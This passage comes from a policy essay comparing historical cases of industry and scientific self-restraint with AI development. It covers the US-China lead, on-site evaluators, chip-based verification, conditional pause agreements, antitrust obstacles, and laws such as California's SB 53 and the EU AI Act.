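This was a serious failure for the three children, but it did not set off a race. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and China made such work a specific crime. A biologist who copied He Jiankui could expect disgrace and perhaps prison, whereas an AI lab that breaks a promise to slow down might gain the lead and give its rivals a reason to follow.

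Scientists issued their next big warning, about mirror bacteria, before anyone could make one. Living cells build their proteins from molecules of one handedness. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, which differ from the usual ones as a left glove differs from a right. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural predators. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away, but asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for the attempt. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped.

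Scientists give up little by not making mirror bacteria, because nobody sells them and chemists can still develop drugs from mirror-image molecules. It is harder to decide which related research to restrict. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins, would help to manufacture those drugs but would also be a step towards a whole mirror cell. It is too early to call the warning a success, because few people have had much reason to ignore it.

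### Responsible Care

Companies have more to gain than scientists from appearing restrained. In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for cutting pollution and graded its own progress.

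King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They collected emissions data from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996 and weighted each chemical by how toxic it was. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Of roughly 1,500 firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than other firms. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

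King and Lenox suspect that membership helped some companies hide poor performance. Outsiders could not easily tell a diligent member from a lazy one, so both benefited from the same reputation. The association had not expelled any member for falling short, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox also point out that the companies had joined forces to protect their reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion while its members' emissions stay the same.

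Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have led campaigners to put more pressure on non-members. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, cites a more favourable analysis in which executives from leading firms used industry meetings to press laggards to comply. The association later moved towards outside verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a Tuck School of Business article by King, credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the programme's reform.

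### Nuclear operators as each other's inspectors

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies running American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, confirms that INPO has no legal authority over these companies. Even so, its inspections are much tougher than anything in Responsible Care.

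As the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the system, INPO sent a team of about 20 people, many borrowed from other plants, to inspect each site every two years. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot, and a plant that received a 5 had to shut down.

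INPO had the backing of two outside organizations. One was the industry's mutual insurer, which required members to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight, and charged more to insure plants with poor grades. The other was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspected plants itself and could close them. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

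INPO has also slowed some companies down. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in INPO's first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems.

The industry's safety record improved a great deal. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Peer inspection can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

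Another drawback is secrecy. INPO told GAO that publishing its reports would make companies defensive and less candid. NRC inspectors can read them, but the public can't. GAO found about twelve cases over two years in which the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

Nuclear companies also had unusually little reason to race. In a presentation, Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists advantages including regional companies that competed less, nearly identical technology and no trade secrets to protect. Safety often saved money too. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

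Those advantages may be disappearing. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Many of the newcomers are start-ups, and some see INPO as red tape. An industry can apparently sustain demanding self-restraint for more than 40 years and still struggle to extend it to new entrants.

### The banks' climate alliance

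The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021 with United Nations backing, was much larger. Members promised to align their lending with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 and to set earlier targets for the most polluting industries. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) puts its peak membership at nearly 150 banks.

Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (*Business as Usual*, 2024) used the European Central Bank's loan records to find out what the promise changed. They compared banks that had joined with banks that had not, before and after joining, and in polluting and cleaner industries. Members did not cut lending to the industries they had targeted any more than other banks did, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 2.6%. Members also did no more to finance renewable power, and their borrowers were no more likely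 to set climate targets or reduce emissions. But members' environmental and social responsibility scores rose after they joined.

A bank could lose its membership for failing to report its progress, but it was unclear whether missing a target carried any penalty. As with Responsible Care, membership improved a bank's reputation whether or not the bank changed its practices.

Some American politicians then alleged that membership in the alliance broke competition law, as Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) notes. The six largest American banks left within about two months of Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Credit and climate change* reports that the remaining members loosened the alliance's climate target in March 2025 to stop others leaving, but HSBC, UBS and Barclays left anyway. The banks still in the alliance then voted to end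 it as a membership body, and in October it announced that it was shutting down.

A hostile government made membership riskier, so competition between banks does not explain the whole collapse. But before banks began leaving, when the promise was still popular, Sastry and colleagues reported that it had not changed lending, so the banks had little to give up by leaving.

### Comparing the cases

The table treats the two attempts at fission secrecy separately because they ended so differently.

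| Case | Number of actors | Cost of restraint | Visibility of a breach | Shared professional culture | Outside enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission secrecy, 1939** | A few laboratories | Credit and funding | High | Strong, but favoured openness | None | Failed |
| **Fission secrecy, 1940** | American physicists in the field | Delayed credit | High | Strong, with a common enemy | Journal editors | Held |
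| **Recombinant DNA** | A small research field | Months of delay | Low until publication | Strong | Grants from the NIH | Held |
| **Embryo editing** | Many laboratories and clinics | Low for most | Low until a birth | Strong, but not universal | Uneven national laws | One known breach |
| **Mirror life** | Few laboratories | Very low so far | Unclear | Strong | Mostly funders | Too early to judge |
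| **Responsible Care** | 130 to 160 firms | Pollution controls | Low | Weak | None within the programme | No faster improvement |
| **INPO** | 26 companies by 2010 | High, partly repaid by reliability | High among members | Strong | Insurer and regulator | Largely worked |
| **Net-Zero Banking Alliance** | Nearly 150 banks | Lost lending, if kept | Partial | Weak | None, and political pressure against it | Dissolved |
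| **AI development** | Four leading labs and several followers | Possibly the lead | High for releases, low for training | Strong among researchers, weaker among companies | Little | Undecided |

In the three cases where restraint held or largely worked, someone outside the competition controlled something that every competitor needed. Physicists needed journals, biologists needed grants, and nuclear companies needed insurance and permission to operate. Competitors also gave up fairly little by holding back, or gained something that partly made up for it. A shared culture seems to help, but it wasn't enough in 1939, when physicists shared a belief in open publication, or in 2018, when He Jiankui ignored his profession's view. Having few actors wasn't enough either, since Joliot's team could break the 1939 pact on its own.

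A few hand-picked cases can't prove that any of these features caused the result. Suppose we leave out mirror life and AI and count three successes among the other seven cases. A feature that appeared in three of the seven at random would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching the successes exactly. With five such features, all unrelated, the chance that at least one would match is about 13%. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the features often occur together and anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended. Successful restraint can also leave little trace, so we probably know of too few examples.

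Subject to those limits, AI development resembles different cases in different respects. The small number of leading labs is an advantage because their chief executives could all meet in private, as nuclear executives do at INPO. Newcomers could, however, cause the same difficulty that nuclear start-ups are causing now.

AI labs would lose more by restraining themselves than any of the fields that succeeded in doing so. A seven-month pause would have been longer than most estimates of the gap between the leading labs, and Anthropic alone has hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments to meet. Customers want reliable models, so some safety work pays for itself, as it did for nuclear operators, but deciding not to build a more powerful model does not.

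How easily rivals can detect a broken promise depends on what was promised. They would soon notice if a lab released a model it had promised to withhold, just as physicists would have noticed a forbidden paper. A broken promise about training would be harder to detect, as it was when chemical companies graded their own progress. INPO dealt with this by having experts from rival companies inspect each nuclear plant, but AI labs have valuable secrets and would be much less willing to let a competitor's engineers in.

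AI researchers often know one another and share worries about catastrophe, much as the biologists of 1974 did. But the biologists who signed Berg's letter could stop their own experiments, while an AI researcher who wants to stop a training run usually has to persuade an employer.

Weak outside enforcement is AI's closest resemblance to the fields that failed to restrain themselves. The auditors promised in the September 2026 White House accord would report to a company's own board, as INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, reports to the executives it inspects. But an INPO grade could raise a plant's insurance bill, and a regulator could read the report behind it and close the plant. The accord attaches no comparable consequences to an AI auditor's findings.

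## Rivals who do not share the value, and rules that can be checked

In the fields whose members restrained themselves, someone outside the competition could withhold a grant, publication in a journal or an operating licence. Nobody has that power over both American and Chinese AI developers. Some developers also reject the value outright, so its supporters need a way to respond to rivals who do not intend to slow down.

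### How far a lead stretches

Dario Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. "If we slow down by more than this amount," he wrote in September, as quoted by Berkowitz, Chinese projects "will pull ahead", which he thinks would be disastrous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. On 6 December he said that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chance of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

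Most estimates of the lead are in months. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. That is close to Amodei's own estimate of six to twelve months. These figures compare released models, so they don't account for unreleased ones on either side.

A seven-month lead allows more than seven months of slower work. If American labs halve their speed and Chinese labs keep theirs, China gains half a month every month and draws level after 14 months. China might also slow down a little, because its developers learn from American models. One method is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. Suppose half of China's pace comes from following the Americans.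 If the Americans then halve their speed, China slows to three-quarters of its current speed, and the lead lasts 28 months. Nobody has measured the share, but people who make the lead argument usually assume it is zero.

Bauschard objects that Amodei treats model capability as decisive and neglects manufacturing, energy and alliances. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

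Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's September essay asked Washington to bar China from buying powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to do more to prevent smuggling and the remote use of data centres in other countries. But the policy may make China less willing to cooperate. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised the enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33.

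Beijing took offence. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The day before, President Trump had played down the calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

### What China has promised

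In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and be open about what their models can do. These promises closely resemble the ones American companies made to the White House in 2023, and neither set includes a promise to slow down.

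The Chinese government has gone further than the American one in some respects. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. But the assessment is mostly about content, starting with material that violates "core socialist values", so a model could pass it and still be dangerous in the ways that worry Amodei.

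Chinese officials also talk about those dangers. Castillo and Chan note that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks", and that Xi Jinping wants a global framework for governing AI. Such statements are easy to make, but the motive is plausible, because a party that wants to control everything has its own reason to fear AI that nobody controls.

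The American and Chinese governments can agree on a narrow rule without sharing a philosophy, even if Yuk Hui is right that each civilisation needs its own account of technology. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because each side would need to see inside the other's data centres. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026, when it said a real pause would need companies in several countries to stop at the same time "under rules everyone could actually verify", according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

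### Newcomers and open weights

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and modify the models. This makes AI cheaper and lets outside researchers study it. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and a user with modest skills can train away its safeguards. If a careful lab withholds a dangerous ability, this protects the public only until an open-weight model acquires the same ability. Parekh writes that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have disagreed all year about open-source AI and China.

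Newcomers are also a problem, since a promise by today's four leading labs doesn't bind a company founded next year. The cost of training keeps most newcomers out for now. But a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about an eighth as many in two years. More companies and countries will be able to afford to do so, and any of them could defect.

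The leaders gain time by holding back, and how much they gain depends on how quickly others can follow. That time is still worth having if the leaders use it to develop safeguards that the followers can copy, but it is worth much less if the followers don't want them.

### Evaluators inside the labs

ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, who under Amodei's plan would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether each company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic's evaluators have started work.

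Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 suggests that even penalties are not always enough. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the time, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the legal power to act. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed a shift towards less assertive supervision.

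Karpf's objection is strongest if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would cheat even if it trusted the others. In an assurance game, information can change behaviour without any penalty. Suppose Lab A thinks there is a 60% chance that Lab B is being careful, which is below the two-thirds required in the illustrative game. An evaluator then clears Lab B. If this evaluator always clears careful labs but also clears one careless lab in five, the probability that B is careful rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88%. This is above the two-thirds threshold, so A now does better by being careful.

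This works only if A trusts the evaluator. A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, and it can redact what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report in November. A law could set the terms of access and let evaluators report to a regulator what they can't tell a competitor.

### Counting chips

Evaluators inside American labs can't see what Chinese labs are doing, and the two leading American labs still disagree about how to measure the speed of progress. Computing power is easier to count. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

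*number of chips* × *operations per second per chip* × *share of capacity in use* × *seconds*

Running at 40% of capacity, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, a threshold in several laws. A hidden cluster of 5,000 such chips would need 19 months. An inspector who can count a developer's chips therefore has a good idea of what it could have trained, without seeing any of its secrets.

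Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used, though. The same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a lab can spread its research over many runs that each stay below the threshold. A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful as methods improve. After two years of improvement at the rate Ho's team found, a run just under 10^26 operations could achieve what once took eight times as many operations.

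Governments could at least find out where the chips are. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the Chip Security bill among three chip-control measures that Amodei supports. The bill would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. American legislators want this to catch smugglers, but two governments that had agreed on a limit could use the same technique to check each other.

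### Promises that wait for enough signatures

A conditional commitment can remove the danger of going first. Suppose two labs in the assurance game each sign a promise that takes effect only when both have signed. If Lab A signs and Lab B refuses, A carries on as before and both get 2. If both sign and keep their word, both get 3. Lab A never risks the 0 it would get by holding back alone, so signing leaves it no worse off.

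Governments use this device in treaties. The Paris climate agreement was to take effect once 55 countries producing 55% of the world's emissions had joined, and it did so within a year. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so the treaty has never come into force. An AI agreement would also have to specify who must join before it takes effect. Any developer with a large data centre could block the agreement if all of them had to join, but Google and xAI could overtake Anthropic and OpenAI if only those two were required.

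The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer had a better design. It took effect once 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and members then restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join less profitable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a similar arrangement in which a coalition of democracies would share chips among its members, deny them to outsiders and gradually admit any country that met its standards. One difference is that the ozone treaty was open to China from the start.

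In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for AI labs to pause together. When a model fails an agreed test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause related work too. Nobody resumes until suitable precautions are in place. The labs could do this voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or under a law. Anthropic's conditional promise, which depends on what "relevant" competitors do, is much vaguer.

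A trigger doesn't stop anyone from cheating afterwards, so the labs would still need inspectors.

### When cooperation is a cartel

Competition law may forbid the most useful promises. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival labs agreed to release models later, or to build weaker ones, a court could treat this as a cartel's pact to limit output. Good motives are a poor defence. In 1978, a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

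The suspicion has some basis. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases concerned companies coordinating to hold back technology that would have reduced air pollution.

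An explicit agreement between labs on pace is legally difficult. Labs have more freedom to write common testing standards or warn each other about hazards, since courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm. They may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, and any lab may slow down alone. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging", while OpenAI has said it will work with other labs with or without government support.

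The government could reduce the antitrust risk of a safety pact between labs in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though such a letter doesn't stop private lawsuits. A 1984 law already reduces the damages that registered research ventures can face. The Defense Production Act gives companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims, and the government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could also pass an exemption for AI safety, but it would have to exclude agreements on prices and customers, or the labs could use a safety pact to raise their profits. A law that set the pace of AI development directly would avoid the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with each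 other.

### From frameworks to statutes

Legislators have already turned parts of the labs' voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
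| **New York's RAISE Act** | Much the same | Similar, with 72 hours to report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| **EU AI Act** | Presumed to cover models over 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 makes a company legally answerable for breaking its own published policy. But the company still writes the policy and may revise it if it publishes its reasons. Promising more also exposes a company to more legal risk, so the law gives it a reason to promise less.

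The fines vary widely. At Anthropic's October 2026 revenue rate, a $1 million fine would equal six and a half minutes of revenue. The European maximum would be about $2.4 billion, or eleven days of revenue, which is large enough for a board to notice. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

None of the three laws limits how fast companies can develop AI. New York's legislature passed a version of its law that banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Europe comes closer to a limit, because companies that sign its code of practice, a recognised way of complying with the AI Act, promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta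 refused to sign.

The US government has meanwhile gained a way to restrict AI models without passing a law. Lawfare described the system in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

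A government that wants to hold back a leading lab can do so within days, even while it talks about winning a race. But the system is a poor basis for trust between rivals. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A lab can't tell whether its competitor passed the same test, or any test. And the system restricts releases, while much of the danger Amodei describes comes from models that companies use internally to build the next generation.

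Congress may replace this arrangement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to give the September accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Under Amodei's alternative, modelled on aviation, independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse), and the government could block a release. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism, which is reasonable given that the government had recently forced his company to withdraw its products.

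### Whether law makes values unnecessary

If rules are what restrain companies, developers' values may not matter. Karpf comes close to this view when he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", so nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Law does make a company's good conduct depend less on its values, just as a camera at a red light makes drivers stop even if they care nothing for pedestrians.

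But such laws need political support. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, after its author had made it much milder than the vetoed bill. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, which also supported the laws in California and New York, gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A company's values can therefore affect its rivals through legislation, even if those rivals would never adopt the values themselves. A careful lab may also support such laws out of self-interest, since it gains if its rivals have to be careful too.

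Writing the law takes judgement as well as will. Amodei warns that under Anthropic's own framework, 95% of the compliance effort could go to requirements that turned out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Lawfare makes a related point about bills that treat AI as a static technology, because the bills' definitions may not fit future models. Legislators have to get much of the information they need from the companies they mean to regulate, so they depend on those companies' honesty.

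The hardest cases come after the law is in force. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, without certain safeguards that its published framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A company that cared mainly about speed had a respectable legal argument for leaving the safeguards out, even though the purpose of the rule gave a reason to add them anyway.

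A weak penalty could even make matters worse. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled at those six, and they stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting apparently came to see lateness as something they could pay for. The sample was small, and companies may respond differently from parents, but a lab that once thought it wrong to release a model before finishing the tests might decide that doing so was worth a $1 million fine.

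Under a system of law, however, the people whose values matter most may be outside the labs. Voters have to care enough to reward politicians who pass strict rules, and inspectors have to care enough to enforce those rules against popular companies. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank fell short on enforcement. In January 2027, Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states can add to, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits when their carelessness causes harm. Judges and juries would then decide what reasonable care means in cases that legislators didn't foresee.
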